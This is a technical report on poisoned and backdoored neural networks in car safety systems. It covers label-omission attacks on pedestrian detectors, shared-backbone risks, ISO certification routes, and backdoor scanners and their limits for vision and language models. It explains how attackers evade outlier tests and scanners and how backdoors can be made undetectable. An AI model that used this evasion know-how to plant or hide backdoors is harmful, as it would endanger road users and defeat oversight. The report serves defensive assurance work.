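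The supplier could reasonably check every test image and a sample of the training images. Two extra reviewers could check 10,000 test images in about 170 hours. The training sample could focus on deleted boxes and labels that changed after approval, but part of it should also be random, because a labeller who knows the targeting rules can avoid triggering them.

It should then compare the results across labellers. A consultant's article in Pharmaceutical Online describes an AI tool that rated the seriousness of manufacturing problems at a drug company. Staff approved each rating, and each looked reasonable. They did not notice that one site's problems were never rated high risk until they compared several months of ratings by site. The model had not learned from that site's data.

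The same comparison could expose the labeller. Suppose, with invented figures, that 500 people label 2,000 images each, and that honest labellers miss a pedestrian in 2% of images. One labeller deliberately leaves out a pedestrian's box in 300 more. The error rate across all million images rises only from 2% to 2.03%, which nobody would notice, but the rate in her own images rises to almost 17%. If reviewers check 5% of everyone's work, which would take about 420 hours, they will find missing boxes in around 17 of her 100 sampled images and in about two of a typical colleague's.

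This comparison works only if each person has their own account. If ten labellers shared hers, the account's error rate would be about 3.5%, which could pass for carelessness. It also requires a limit on how many images each person labels. If she labelled 30,000, the same 300 omissions could leave her error rate at only about 3%. Even with that limit, an attacker who needs only a few dozen omissions could hide them, and the comparison would not reveal several labellers who each left out a few.

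## How can a third-party backbone be accepted in a certified safety function?

A supplier can require audit trails in its contract with a labelling firm, but it has no contract with the publisher of a free backbone. ISO 26262 offers three ways to reuse a component that someone else developed, and a public backbone fits none of them. Developers can instead treat the backbone as a starting point and verify the finished detector as if it were new. This verification can establish how the detector performs on ordinary inputs, but it doesn't rule out a backdoor. A second detector can limit the damage from a backdoor if it isn't derived from the same backbone.

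### Qualifying the backbone as a software component

Part 8 of ISO 26262 lets a developer reuse existing software, such as a mathematics library, after qualifying it. The table compares the main evidence needed for qualification with what a backbone's publisher typically provides.

| Evidence for qualification | What a public backbone usually comes with |
|---|---|
| A specification of functions, interfaces and known faults | Input size, a list of layers and perhaps a note on limitations |
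| Tests against that specification, including abnormal conditions | A score on a public collection of photographs |
| Suitability for the intended use | Nothing specific to emergency braking |
| A development process based on a recognised standard | A research paper or a training script |

The specification is the hardest to supply afterwards. A backbone turns an image into hundreds of feature values, and nobody has defined what each value should be for, say, a person standing in the rain. *An Analysis of ISO 26262* (2017) argues that some perception tasks cannot be specified, even in principle. It adds that training data are always incomplete, which violates the assumption that engineers can fully specify a component and verify each refinement. It proposes separate safety requirements for such functions rather than banning them.

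A complete specification would still not be enough, because the qualification holds only for an unchanged implementation and fine-tuning changes the weights. The supplier could preserve the qualification by freezing the backbone and training only the layers on top. But some backdoors survive only if the user freezes layers, so freezing the backbone could also preserve a backdoor.

### A safety element out of context

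Chip makers often develop a microcontroller before they know which car will use it. ISO 26262 calls such a part a safety element out of context. Its developer follows the standard, writes down assumptions about the future vehicle, and leaves the carmaker to confirm them.

A commercial publisher could develop a backbone this way, assuming, for example, a forward-facing camera of a certain resolution and a user who retrains every layer. A university that released its backbone five years ago did none of this work, and the supplier cannot do it later on the university's behalf.

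Tampering doesn't fit well into the list of assumptions either. A carmaker can use its own vehicle to check assumptions about supply voltage or camera position, but not to check whether anyone poisoned the pretraining images, so the publisher would have to provide evidence that nobody did.

The supplier can still use this route for the finished detector, which it may want to sell to several carmakers. It would then be responsible for the backbone as part of its own product.

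### Proven in use

A developer can also argue from field experience with an unchanged or nearly unchanged component in a similar use. The standard's target for incidents that could violate a safety goal is fewer than one in 100 million hours of operation for ASIL B and fewer than one in a billion hours for ASIL D.

If incidents occur at a constant rate λ, the chance of seeing none in t hours is e^(−λt). The standard uses a confidence of 70%, so this chance may be at most 0.3, which gives

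t = −ln(0.3) / λ ≈ 1.2 / λ.

ASIL B therefore requires 120 million hours without an incident, which 300,000 cars would accumulate in one year if each were driven for 400 hours. ASIL D would require three million cars over the same period.

Millions of downloads of a popular backbone can't be counted as operating hours, because its users may apply it to unrelated tasks, such as sorting photographs or counting cells, and nobody collects data on its failures. A supplier's existing detector could reach the required hours, but if the supplier retrains it, they have to justify applying the earlier operating record to the new version.

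Those hours provide almost no evidence about whether a detector contains a dormant backdoor, because a detector with one builds up the same failure-free record as a detector without one.

### Verifying the finished detector afresh

The remaining route gives the backbone no credit. Hawkins follows it in his traffic-sign example, where the detector reuses weights from a truck. The safety analysis requires the detector to detect a stop sign in 95% of the frames where one is within 80 metres. The developers translate this and two other requirements into a minimum score of 0.90 for mean average precision, a measure that combines missed, false and misplaced detections. They train many candidate networks, choose the one with the best balance between missed and false detections, and log their reasons. A robustness test then measures how much haze the chosen network tolerates before its score falls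 below 0.90.

This approach is sound for ordinary performance. A network trained from scratch begins with random weights, and no one requires a record of their origin. If the truck's weights had been a poor starting point, the tests would have shown it.

The comparison fails for poisoning because downloaded weights, unlike random ones, may contain a backdoor. The robustness requirement in the example covers rain, fog, glare, lighting, obscured signs and damaged signs, but no such list includes a secret trigger. Choosing among many candidates doesn't help either when they all start from the same weights.

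Testers can narrow the gap a little by error guessing, which Hawkins lists as a method for deriving test cases. They use experience to add cases that might fail, and these could include the patches, reflections and everyday objects from published attacks. This would take little effort and might catch an attacker who copied one of them.

### What ISO/PAS 8800 adds

Fine-tuning is a form of transfer learning, which reuses what a network learned on one task for another. In the contents list of ISO's August 2024 draft, transfer learning appears in Annex G, among measures that make training safer, and takes up about a page at most. The annex is only informative, so an assessor could use it to question a supplier's choice of backbone but could not reject the detector for departing from the annex.

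Clause 15 matters more because it covers confidence in AI development frameworks and the software tools developers use to build models. According to Validas' *ISO/PAS 8800*, a page from a company that sells tool qualification, the tool rules in ISO 26262 apply here, including to annotation and training tools.

Under those rules, the developer first decides whether a fault in the tool could put an error into the product or hide one. If so, the developer then judges how likely someone is to notice. These judgements give the tool a tool confidence level (TCL) from 1 to 3. Only TCL2 and TCL3 tools need qualification.

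PyTorch, a framework for training networks, is clearly a tool in this sense. A backbone is harder to classify because it helps to build the detector and then becomes part of it. If the supplier classified the backbone only as a tool, the rules for product software would not apply to the weights in the car, so the supplier should treat those weights as part of the product.

### Foundation models in the car and in the labelling process

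A foundation model is a large pretrained network that developers adapt to many tasks, now including driving. Abbaspour and colleagues describe vision-language-action models, which turn camera images directly into a planned path and generate an explanation of the decision in words. Two of their examples, AutoVLA and Alpamayo-1, combine fast reactions with slower step-by-step reasoning for rare or complex scenes.

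The pedestrian detector produces bounding boxes, which engineers can compare with radar. A network that maps images directly to a driving path may not produce boxes, so a backdoor could alter the path without causing a missing box that engineers could notice. *An Analysis of ISO 26262* recommended in 2017 that the standard allow machine learning only in individual components, because wider use would rule out most system safety techniques. Newer driving models go well beyond that limit.

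Other foundation models are never deployed in the car. In the pipeline that Abbaspour and colleagues describe, offline models propose labels, and a second stage built on SAM and OpenCLIP checks the labels for errors. This check is needed because labelling models make unpredictable mistakes, which take people a long time to find.

Few rules cover such models. The Bureau of Indian Standards' *Artificial Intelligence* (2024), a reprint of the international technical report ISO/IEC TR 5469, classifies AI in safety systems by use. Level A covers AI inside the safety system, level B covers AI used only to develop it, and level C covers AI with an indirect influence on safety. ISO links the guidance in ISO/PAS 8800 to levels A and C but not B. Its catalogue entry adds that the document has no specific guidelines for software tools that use AI, so a labelling model falls under the general tool rules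 at best.

Under those rules, a labelling model may rate TCL1 if a person compares every proposed label with the image, because someone will probably notice an error. If reviewers see only one image in twenty, TCL3 is more realistic and the supplier must qualify the model. A common qualification method is to run the tool on examples with known answers, but a backdoored labelling model would pass that test as easily as a backdoored detector would.

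A corrupted labelling model does harm only if its trigger appears in the supplier's recordings. Suppose the model doesn't label anyone carrying the patterned bag. If one pedestrian in 10,000 carries it, a dataset of three million pedestrians will contain 300 without a bounding box, which could be enough to plant the backdoor in the detector. If nobody carries the bag, the labels will be correct and the detector won't learn the backdoor. The attacker therefore needs a trigger that is common enough to appear in the dataset but too rare for reviewers to notice a pattern.

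The supplier has an easier defence during labelling than in the car. Labelling doesn't have to finish within a few milliseconds, so the supplier can run several models from unrelated publishers and send every disagreement to a person.

A teacher model belongs in the same category. Abbaspour and colleagues describe NVIDIA's Alpamayo as an open-source suite of teachers, which developers use to help train other models. A teacher can stay in the data centre, but its outputs shape the network in the car, so the supplier should check those outputs as it checks labels.

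### Two detectors from one backbone

Suppose the carmaker installs two pedestrian detectors from different suppliers, and each misses one pedestrian in 1,000. The car brakes if either detector sees someone. If the misses are independent, both fail together in

1/1,000 × 1/1,000 = 1/1,000,000

of encounters. Now suppose that both suppliers fine-tuned the same poisoned backbone. Let q be the share of encounters in which the trigger is present, and s the chance that both detectors then miss. The joint miss rate becomes

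(1 − q) × 1/1,000,000 + q × s.

With s at 0.9 and the trigger present in one encounter in a million, the risk for the person with the bag rises from one in a million to nine in ten. The average rate across all encounters rises only to about 1.9 in a million, which looks tolerable because it does not show how the risk is concentrated on that person.

Even without an attacker, it is doubtful that the two detectors fail independently, since both may struggle with dark clothing at night. The carmaker can measure how often they fail together by testing both on the same 100,000 pedestrians. Each detector should miss about 100, and independent detectors would almost never miss the same one. If both miss the same 20 people, the joint rate is one in 5,000, which is 200 times the one in a million calculated by assuming independence. But if the test set doesn't contain the trigger, the test measures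 only the misses that the detectors naturally share.

Braking for a person who isn't there is also dangerous, so a carmaker may want both detectors to agree before the car brakes. The car then misses a pedestrian whenever either detector does, about twice in 1,000 encounters, and a backdoor in one of them is enough to cause a miss.

ISO 26262 requires a dependent failure analysis before a developer claims that redundant elements are independent. Engineers look for anything that could disable both, such as a shared power supply, the same compiler or identical parts. For learned components, they should also check for a shared backbone, training data or labelling models. File names and hashes won't reveal a common origin, because each supplier's fine-tuning changes the weights. The carmaker has to ask both suppliers which models their networks were derived from, back to the first pretraining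 run. Competing suppliers may refuse to tell a shared customer, but they could tell an independent assessor.

ISO/IEC TR 5469 recommends combining redundancy with diversity and lists ways to achieve diversity, including different teams, labelling rules, training data and sensors. The list has no separate entry for pretrained weights, so two teams could use different street images and labelling rules, satisfy most of the list and still share a backbone. The report also suggests using simulation to demonstrate that redundant networks have no common cause failures. Simulation can expose a shared weakness in fog, but it would expose a shared backdoor only if the simulation included the trigger.

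A different kind of sensor is a stronger safeguard. Ink on a bag doesn't change the bag's radar echo, although radar is worse than a camera at telling a standing person from a post. If the radar channel were good enough, ISO 26262 would let the carmaker assign the whole ASIL to it. The camera's backbone would then need no ASIL evidence, but it could still cause harm.

### What companies and assessors accept

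Current practice favours fresh verification, as in the traffic-sign example. SGS's *Introducing ISO PAS 8800 Functional Safety for AI in Road Vehicles* (2025) advertises certification of products, processes and staff under a framework that combines ISO/PAS 8800, ISO 26262 and ISO 21448. None of the three is mainly concerned with deliberate attacks, so such a certificate is not evidence that a backbone is free of tampering unless the assessor checked for that separately.

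ISO/IEC TR 5469 allows an assessor to be stricter. It places a technology in Class II if existing safety standards don't fully cover it but extra methods can close the gap, and in Class III if no known methods can. It says deep learning models probably fall into one of these two classes. A supplier will argue for Class II, citing its verification results. An assessor who regards an undetectable backdoor as an open gap could reply that a backbone of unknown origin belongs in Class III.

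Retraining from controlled data would avoid that argument, and the computing is cheap for a small backbone. In 2018 the teaching group fast.ai trained a ResNet50 on the 1.28 million photographs of the standard public ImageNet collection in 18 minutes, for about $40 of rented computing. The main expense is obtaining a collection of comparable size whose origin the supplier can vouch for. A supplier with a large archive of fleet recordings could use self-supervised pretraining, in which the network learns, for example, to fill in hidden parts of an image. This needs no labels, so neither a labelling firm nor a model publisher could interfere, but it takes more computing and the resulting detector may be less accurate. Few suppliers could do the same for a vision-language driving model, which needs far more data and computing than a ResNet50.

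## Can screening show that a finished model has no backdoor?

An assessor who doubts the origin of a backbone may ask the supplier to screen the finished detector for signs of a backdoor, but screening cannot show that there is none. The best scanners find most of the backdoors in large test collections, including collections of object detectors, if the trigger is of a kind the scanner looks for. Few of these tests included an attacker who had tried to evade the scanner. Cryptographers have proved that some backdoors escape every practical test, but when the examiner can read the weights, the proof covers only very simple networks.

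### What the examiner has to work with

*DeBackdoor* (Popovic, Sadeghi and colleagues, 2025) compares detection methods by what the examiner needs to use them. The table applies a similar division to the pedestrian detector.

| The examiner has | Typical method | Who could use it |
|---|---|---|
| The training data | Look for examples that the network processes differently from others with the same label | The supplier, for its own street images but not for the backbone's pretraining images |
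| The weights | Reconstruct a trigger | The supplier, or a carmaker that receives a readable weights file |
| The weights, plus many similar models known to be clean or backdoored | Train a classifier to tell the two kinds apart | A company that can afford to train hundreds of example detectors |
| Only the ability to run the model | Search for a trigger by trial and error | The carmaker |

Two methods from 2018 are the usual examples of screening training data. Activation clustering takes all training images with the same label, records the values each one produces in the network's last hidden layer, and uses those values to split the images into two groups. If the label "speed limit" covers both real speed-limit signs and stop signs with a yellow square, the altered stop signs tend to form a small group of their own. The spectral signatures method finds the direction in which those values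 vary most and scores each image by how far it lies along that direction. Poisoned images tend to score highest, so the examiner removes the highest-scoring images and retrains the network.

Both methods compare examples that share a label, so they are poorly suited to finding missing boxes. A pedestrian without a box has no label, and training treats that person as background, along with walls, trees and parked cars. A few hundred pedestrians would be hard to pick out from such a varied group.

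### How Neural Cleanse reconstructs a trigger

Neural Cleanse (2019) is the model for many later scanners. It needs the weights of an image classifier and some clean images, but no poisoned ones. For each class t, it looks for the smallest patch that makes the classifier assign any image to t. A patch consists of a pattern p, which holds the colours, and a mask m, which determines how strongly the pattern covers each pixel, from 0 for not at all to 1 for completely. The altered image is

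x′ = (1 − m) · x + m · p.

The method then adjusts m and p step by step to minimise

average of L(f(x′), t) + λ · (sum of the mask values).

The first term is small when the classifier assigns the altered images to t. The second term, weighted by λ, penalizes the size of the mask. Without this penalty, the search could cover every image with a picture of a speed-limit sign.

After repeating this for every class, the examiner has one mask size per class and looks for an outlier. Suppose a classifier has nine classes of traffic sign, and the masks for eight of them cover 88, 92, 96, 100, 103, 104, 107 and 110 pixels, while the mask for "speed limit" covers 12. The median is 100, and the median distance from it is 7 pixels. Neural Cleanse multiplies that distance by 1.4826 to make it comparable to a standard deviation, which gives about 10.4 pixels. The speed-limit mask is 88 pixels below the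 median, or 8.5 of these units, and the method flags anything more than 2 units below. In a clean classifier, turning every sign into a speed-limit sign requires redrawing much of the image, but a backdoor allows a small change to do it.

The outlier test assumes that the trigger is small and that only one or a few classes have one, so it can miss a colour filter over the whole image. Popovic and colleagues explain that an attacker can also evade the test by giving every class its own target, because many masks are then small and none stands out. The test can also miss a trigger that works only on stop signs, because it searches for a patch that works on every image.

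The problem with screening the pedestrian detector is simpler. If it recognises only pedestrians, cyclists and vehicles, it has too few classes for an outlier test, and the output the attacker wants, "no pedestrian", is not a class.

### What TrojAI found

IARPA, the research agency of the US intelligence community, ran a programme called TrojAI to develop and test scanners. *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence (TrojAI) Final Report* (Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues, 2026) describes a series of test rounds that began in 2020. NIST and its partners built 19,264 models, roughly half of them with backdoors. Research teams submitted scanners, which NIST ran on models the teams had not seen. The table gives the best listed result for trigger reconstruction in six rounds.

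| Round | Models in the test set | Best AUC |
|---|---|---|
| Image classification, February 2021 | 288 | 0.93 |
| Object detection, August 2022 | 144 | 0.96 |
| Image classification, September 2022 | 216 | 0.86 |
| Object detection, February 2023 | 185 | 0.93 |
| Detection of malicious network traffic, February 2024 | 48 | 0.71 |
| Language models, April 2024 | 12 | 1.00 |

AUC, the area under the ROC curve, is the chance that the scanner gives a randomly chosen backdoored model a higher suspicion score than a randomly chosen clean one. Guessing gives 0.5. An AUC of 0.93 therefore doesn't mean that the scanner catches 93% of backdoored models. That share depends on the score above which the user rejects a model, and a lower cutoff catches more backdoors but also rejects more clean models.

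The perfect score for language models comes from only 12 test models, and all the backdoors in that round worked on more than 95% of triggered inputs. The evaluators later ran the four best scanners on 12 models with less reliable backdoors. The scores varied widely, and the worst was close to guessing. In an earlier round on question answering, less reliable backdoors typically lowered scores by less than 0.05. A backdoor that hides a pedestrian half the time could still kill people, so a supplier should ask whether a scanner's test set included less reliable backdoors.

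Scanners also overfitted to the models used to develop them. In the February 2021 round, one team's early entries did very well on the training models and badly on unseen ones. Some scanners that succeeded in one image round did poorly on the rounds before and after it, although later entries from one team did better across rounds. According to Reese and colleagues, many scanners still worked after a change of architecture but were very sensitive to settings such as the learning rate. A published score may therefore not hold for a supplier's own network.

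Trigger reconstruction was arguably the most successful approach. Methods that look only for statistical oddities in the weights were faster but became much less effective on large models. Large language models are still an unsolved security challenge despite the perfect score, according to the report. Its reasons are that there are too many possible inputs to search and that a trigger can be an abstract idea or the context of a conversation. The test models had simpler triggers, such as fixed words and phrases.

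NIST made the triggers harder to detect from round to round, but it built each set of models before teams submitted scanners for it. The scores therefore show only how well the scanners work against an attacker who does not adapt to them. One of the teams showed that an attacker can make a backdoor harder for this kind of search to find without making it less effective.

### Tests on object detectors

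The two object-detection rounds are the most relevant evidence for the pedestrian detector. Their triggers could change an object's class, add a false bounding box, move a box or delete one. In one example, a detector found every zebra in a photograph except the one with a patch on it.

Searching an object detector takes much longer than searching a classifier, because the scanner has to consider many boxes as well as many pairs of classes. Older scanners, including Neural Cleanse, averaged 50 hours per model, while the rules allowed ten minutes. ODSCAN, developed mainly at Purdue University, needed a few hundred seconds. It first picks the pairs of classes most likely to be involved, such as a cat misidentified as a dog. It then optimises a patch near objects of the first class, initially for all boxes and then only for those that respond most strongly. The patch has to be a polygon, because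 its developers considered other kinds of trigger hard to create in the physical world. Finally, ODSCAN checks how often the patch works and how confident the detector is.

On 594 object detectors, 304 clean and 290 backdoored, ODSCAN reached an average accuracy of 94%, compared with 61% for scanners adapted from image classification. The 94% figure combines missed backdoors with false alarms and averages over six kinds of backdoor, so it does not measure how well ODSCAN detects backdoors that delete boxes, the kind that matters most for braking. The restriction to polygons suits a printed pattern on a bag much better than it suits the umbrella trigger in *CIS-BA*.

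Screening is difficult partly because clean detectors also have weaknesses. Researchers found patches that worked more than half the time on detectors nobody had tampered with, while patches reconstructed from backdoored detectors often worked only 50% to 70% of the time. Reese and colleagues call the weaknesses in clean detectors natural trojans. They count as false alarms in a test of scanners, but a supplier should not dismiss them, because a patch that hides pedestrians is dangerous whether or not anyone planted the weakness.

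### Scanning without seeing the weights

A carmaker may receive the detector only as a program that it can run. DeBackdoor works under this restriction and needs only a small set of clean images. The examiner chooses a family of triggers, such as patches, and DeBackdoor starts with a random trigger from that family. It repeatedly changes a pixel, the trigger's shape or its position, and keeps changes that make the trigger more effective. Early in the search, it also accepts some changes that make the trigger less effective, to avoid getting stuck on a mediocre one.

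The plain success rate is a poor guide for this search, because it stays the same until an image actually changes class. Popovic and colleagues therefore use a smooth version. For each image, let δ be the probability of the target class minus the highest probability of any other class. The score is the average of

1 / (1 + e^(−sδ)),

where s sets how sharply the score rises around zero. With s = 10, a change that moves δ from −0.40 to −0.25 raises an image's score from 0.02 to 0.08. The classifier's answer is still the same, but the search now knows that it is moving in the right direction.

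The researchers tested DeBackdoor on 2,000 models from a public competition and on others they trained themselves, including classifiers for German traffic signs. The AUC was 1.0 for triggers blended into the whole image and for two attacks, WaNet and LIRA, whose triggers differ from image to image. For patch triggers, it was 1.0 on three of the four datasets and 0.9 on handwritten digits, where some patches were large enough to redraw the digit.

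A detector with a perfect AUC can still misclassify models if its threshold is badly set. For WaNet, the researchers flagged a model if DeBackdoor found a trigger that scored above 95%. In models with a LIRA backdoor, the triggers it found scored between 59% and 99% on average, depending on the dataset and the variant of the attack. The 95% threshold would miss many of these models, even though clean models scored only 10% to 16% in the same search. An examiner who doesn't know which attack to expect has no obvious way to set the threshold.

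The attacks came from earlier papers, so their inventors had not designed them to evade DeBackdoor. The models were also image classifiers. With an object detector, the search would have far more possibilities to try, and it would have to run the detector for every small change to a patch.

### Comparing models from two suppliers

An examiner with two independently trained models for the same task can look for inputs on which their outputs differ. *Lie Detector* (Wang, Liang and colleagues, 2025) describes a method for customers who outsource training to two providers. Like Neural Cleanse, it searches for a mask and a pattern, but it looks for a patch that makes the two networks process the same images differently.

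Two networks may have different layers, so their internal values do not correspond one to one. The method instead records, for each network, how similar its internal values are for every pair of images. This gives two tables, K₁ and K₂, and their agreement is

tr(K₁K₂) / (‖K₁‖ · ‖K₂‖).

The numerator multiplies matching entries and sums the products, and the denominator corrects for the size of the numbers. The result is 1 if both networks have the same pattern of similarities. A patch that sharply lowers this value may be a trigger in one of the networks. Because clean networks also have accidental triggers, the method then fine-tunes the suspect model and uses how it responds to distinguish a planted trigger from an accidental one.

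Across seven attacks, Wang and colleagues report detection accuracy 5.4%, 1.6% and 11.9% better than the best earlier methods for three types of training. They assume that a dishonest provider knows the architecture and training process but not how the customer will check the model. They say this keeps the method robust against attackers who adapt, but the assumption only excludes those attackers from the test.

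A carmaker with two pedestrian detectors could try the comparison if both suppliers gave it access to the networks' internal values. However, the comparison could miss a backdoor that both detectors had inherited from a shared backbone.

### Scanners for language models

Several scanners published in 2026 examine language models that anyone can download. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (Matsuoka, 2026) reports the results of Microsoft's scanner, Trigger in the Haystack, on models with 270 million to 14 billion weights. *Weight-Space Backdoors in Open-Weight LLMs* (Tanveer, 2026), also from Microsoft, presents Neural Sentinel, which combines weight analysis with a search for triggers. *TokenScanner* (2026) instead checks small add-ons for image generators by going through every word fragment in the model's vocabulary.

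| Scanner | Backdoored models flagged | Clean models flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Trigger in the Haystack | 36 of 41 | 0 of 13 |
| Neural Sentinel | 4 of 5 | None as "backdoored", but all 17 as "suspicious" |
| TokenScanner | 96.55% | 10.95% |

Neural Sentinel also rated the fifth backdoored model "suspicious", so it cleared none of the models. A supplier that investigated every suspicious result would have had to investigate all the clean models. Tanveer also used these models while developing the scanner, which tends to make the result look better than it should. Microsoft's other scanner raised no false alarms, but 13 clean models are too few to rule out a false-alarm rate of, say, 15%.

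*A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights* (Khilar, 2026) reports one of the few tests of a screening method against an attacker who knew the method. The method uses only the model's weights to identify the word fragment most likely to belong to a trigger. On two small language models, it identified a correct fragment for all 14 ordinary backdoors. Khilar then trained eight models with a penalty for being detectable in this way, and the correct fragment did not rank first overall in any of them. Traces remained in the weights, since the fragment still ranked first in at least one of the places the method examines, but the examiner would not have known which place to trust.

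Poisoning without a trigger can evade this kind of scanner. *Localize-and-Detect* (2026) describes a test of a publicly released scanner on 18 language models whose poisoned training had biased their answers across a whole task. The scanner flagged none of them, and its typical suspicion score was slightly lower for the poisoned models than for the clean ones. A pedestrian detector poisoned to miss people in wheelchairs could also pass a scan, so scanning cannot replace testing on that group.

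### Backdoors that no practical test can find

All these failures could be faults of particular scanners that someone will eventually correct. *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (2022), by the cryptographers Goldwasser, Kim, Vaikuntanathan and Zamir, shows that some backdoors are out of reach of any scanner. In their definition, a test D examines a model and answers 1 if it considers the model backdoored. A backdoor is undetectable if, for every test that runs in a feasible time, the difference

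|P(D = 1 for an honestly trained model) − P(D = 1 for a backdoored model)|

is too small to be of any use. A test that flags 90% of such backdoored models would then also flag about 90% of honest ones.

Their first construction works for any classifier. The attacker adds a check that treats one part of the input as a message and another as its digital signature, and changes the model's answer if the signature is valid. Finding a trigger by trial and error would amount to forging a signature, so the proof assumes only that secure signatures exist, as much of internet security already does. The backdoor is hidden only from an examiner who can run the model but not inspect its internals, because someone with full access to the network could find the added check.

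The second construction works even if the examiner has all the weights and the training data, but it covers far fewer networks. It applies to a method called random Fourier features and to networks with one hidden layer of a common type (ReLU), in which the first layer consists of random numbers that training doesn't change. The attacker draws those numbers from a slightly distorted distribution with a secret direction built into it, then does the rest of the training normally. Detecting the distortion would require solving a problem that cryptographers believe is infeasible. For random Fourier features, the problem is related to those underlying the newest quantum-resistant encryption. For the ReLU networks, it is a version of sparse principal component analysis, finding a faint pattern that involves only a few of many variables.

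A ResNet50 backbone has dozens of trained layers, so the second proof does not apply to it. *Injecting Undetectable Backdoors in Obfuscated Neural Networks and Language Models* (2024), by Kalavasis and colleagues, extends the idea to deep networks, but only if the publisher releases the model in a scrambled form that runs normally without revealing how it works. The scrambling relies on a cryptographic technique that is still far too slow for practical use. A scrambled backbone would also look suspicious unless honest publishers scrambled theirs too.

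The theorems rule out a general guarantee, because a scanner that certified every kind of model as clean would have to do what the proofs show to be infeasible. They shouldn't be treated as a forecast, since real attackers don't need the constructions in the proofs and often couldn't use them. The labeller who leaves out boxes has no control over the network's random numbers. A signature has to reach the network bit for bit, and a pattern on a bag, seen through a dirty lens in changing light, would not. Ordinary backdoors have escaped scanners without any cryptography, as the tests of BadBone showed.

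Some researchers have therefore looked for guarantees that don't depend on detection. Goldwasser and colleagues showed in 2024 that, for certain simple kinds of function, a user can remove the effect of a backdoor without finding out whether there is one. *ServeGuard* (Dahlem and Vieira, 2026) proposes a method for adapters, small add-ons that change how a language model behaves. The publisher builds the adapter to respond only to those parts of the model's internal state that a declared safety monitor also reads, so that one kind of hidden channel cannot exist, and proves this without revealing all the weights. In the paper's tests, creating a proof took 6 to 48 seconds and checking it took less than half a second. The guarantee doesn't cover a backdoor that works through something the monitor does read, or one already in the base model.

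### What a clean scan of the pedestrian detector shows

Suppose the supplier scans the detector for polygon patches on or near a pedestrian that cover up to a tenth of the person and make the person's bounding box disappear, and finds none that works on more than 30% of the test images. The supplier then has reasonable evidence that the detector contains no crude BadNets-style backdoor triggered by a visible patch. It has little evidence about other possible triggers, such as umbrellas, gestures, mud on the lens or the movements of nearby cars, because the scan didn't cover them.

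Even for patches, the strength of the evidence depends on how often the scanner finds backdoors in detectors like this one. The supplier can measure this by scanning clean copies of its own detector along with copies trained to have backdoors, including some backdoors that delete boxes and some that work only half the time. People who did not configure the scanner should choose the triggers. Otherwise, the supplier may test only the attacks the scanner was built for.

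A clean scan is also stronger evidence against some attackers than against others. The labeller never sees the trained detector, so she cannot check whether her backdoor passes a scan, although she may happen to choose a trigger that the scanner doesn't cover. A model publisher can run any public scanner on the backbone before releasing it and adjust the weights until the scan is clean. It cannot be sure that the backdoor will still pass after the supplier fine-tunes the network, but it can test this by fine-tuning its own copies. A malicious supplier has the finished detector and, if the contract names the scanner, knows which test the detector has to pass. A carmaker that wants a scan to protect it against its own supplier should therefore have someone else run it, with a method and a set of triggers that the supplier does not learn in advance.

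## What may a safety case claim from provenance and screening evidence?

A supplier that has signed, audited and scanned its pedestrian detector can defend the claim that it looked for certain kinds of backdoor and found none, but not the claim that the detector contains none. A carmaker can infer little about risk from the first claim. The safety case needs a claim that the risk from tampering is acceptably low, and the supplier can defend that mainly where something other than the suspect network limits the harm.

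### Three possible claims

| Claim | Evidence it would need | Can the supplier defend it? |
|---|---|---|
| Absence: the detector contains no backdoor | A test that finds every possible backdoor, or certainty about everyone who handled the data, tools and weights | No |
| Search: an assessor looked for stated kinds of backdoor and found none | A scan report for this exact file, and a detection rate measured on copies with planted backdoors | Yes, as a statement about the search |
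| Risk: the risk from tampering is acceptably low, given all controls | The search, records of origin, label checks, a second kind of sensor and a plan for incidents | Sometimes, depending on what happens if the detector has a backdoor after all |

Provenance and screening evidence cannot support a claim that a model has no backdoors, because no scanner covers every trigger and a signature doesn't show what happened before signing. This claim is also stronger than the automotive documents require. ISO describes ISO/PAS 8800 as a basis for claiming "the absence of unreasonable risk", and the verification requirement that Hawkins lists calls for confidence, not proof, that there is no unintended functionality. A single working trigger would refute the claim and undermine everything the safety team had concluded from it.

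A carmaker can use a claim that screening found no backdoors if the claim identifies the file by its digest and states which kinds of trigger the search covered, the success rate above which the assessor would have reported a backdoor, and the share of planted backdoors that the scanner found. Without these details, the claim is nearly worthless. A detailed claim would remain true even if someone later discovered another kind of backdoor, so it is not enough to support the safety case on its own.

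### Why test mileage does not help

Suppose the detector misses a share p of pedestrians, and the carmaker tests it on n independent encounters. The chance of seeing no miss is (1 − p)^n. The largest p that still leaves a 5% chance of this is the 95% upper bound:

(1 − p)^n = 0.05, so p ≈ −ln(0.05) / n ≈ 3/n.

A million encounters without a miss would therefore show, with 95% confidence, that the detector misses at most three pedestrians in a million.

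*Safety Integrity Framework for Automated Driving* (Werling, Faller and colleagues, 2025) describes the methods behind BMW's first system that lets drivers take their eyes off the road, which works in motorway traffic jams. It uses a related estimate of failure probability, (f + 1)/(n + 2) for f failures in n trials, so 1,000 trials without a failure give about 1 in 1,000. In the paper's example, engineers re-enact a dangerous scene on a test track, each time with conditions picked at random from a distribution learned from customers' cars.

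Both calculations assume that every trial has the same failure probability and that road users will meet conditions like those in the trials. An attacker breaks the second assumption. *Detecting Backdoors in Neural Networks Using Novel Feature-Based Anomaly Detection* (2020) treats ordinary and triggered inputs as two separate distributions. Test drives sample only ordinary inputs, so 3/n bounds the miss rate for ordinary pedestrians but not for people with the patterned bag.

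Mileage can help a little if the trigger also occurs by chance. Let q be the share of ordinary encounters that contain the trigger, and s the share of those in which it makes the detector miss the person. The chance that n encounters include no triggered miss is about e^(−nqs). With a million encounters and s at 0.9, the carmaker has a 95% chance of at least one such miss if the trigger appears in 3.3 encounters per million. But real detectors also miss people for ordinary reasons, so one missed person with an unusual bag would be hard to notice among thousands of other misses. If nobody carries the pattern until the attacker prints it, q is zero and no amount of earlier driving will produce a triggered miss.

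*Integrating Testing and Operation-related Quantitative Evidences in Assurance Cases to Argue Safety* (2022) warns that a quantitative argument overestimates safety if it ignores the quality of the test data or use outside the intended scope. Engineers can often estimate how much of a car's driving happens in untested weather conditions, but they have no comparable way to estimate how often attacks will occur.

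### How far a clean scan lowers the probability

Bayes' rule shows how much a scan should change the estimated probability of a backdoor. In an invented example, one detector in 1,000 has a backdoor, and the scanner flags 90% of backdoored detectors and 5% of clean ones. Out of a million detectors, 100 of the 1,000 backdoored ones and 949,050 of the 999,000 clean ones pass the scan. The probability that a detector that passes has a backdoor is therefore 100 in 949,150, or about 1 in 9,500.

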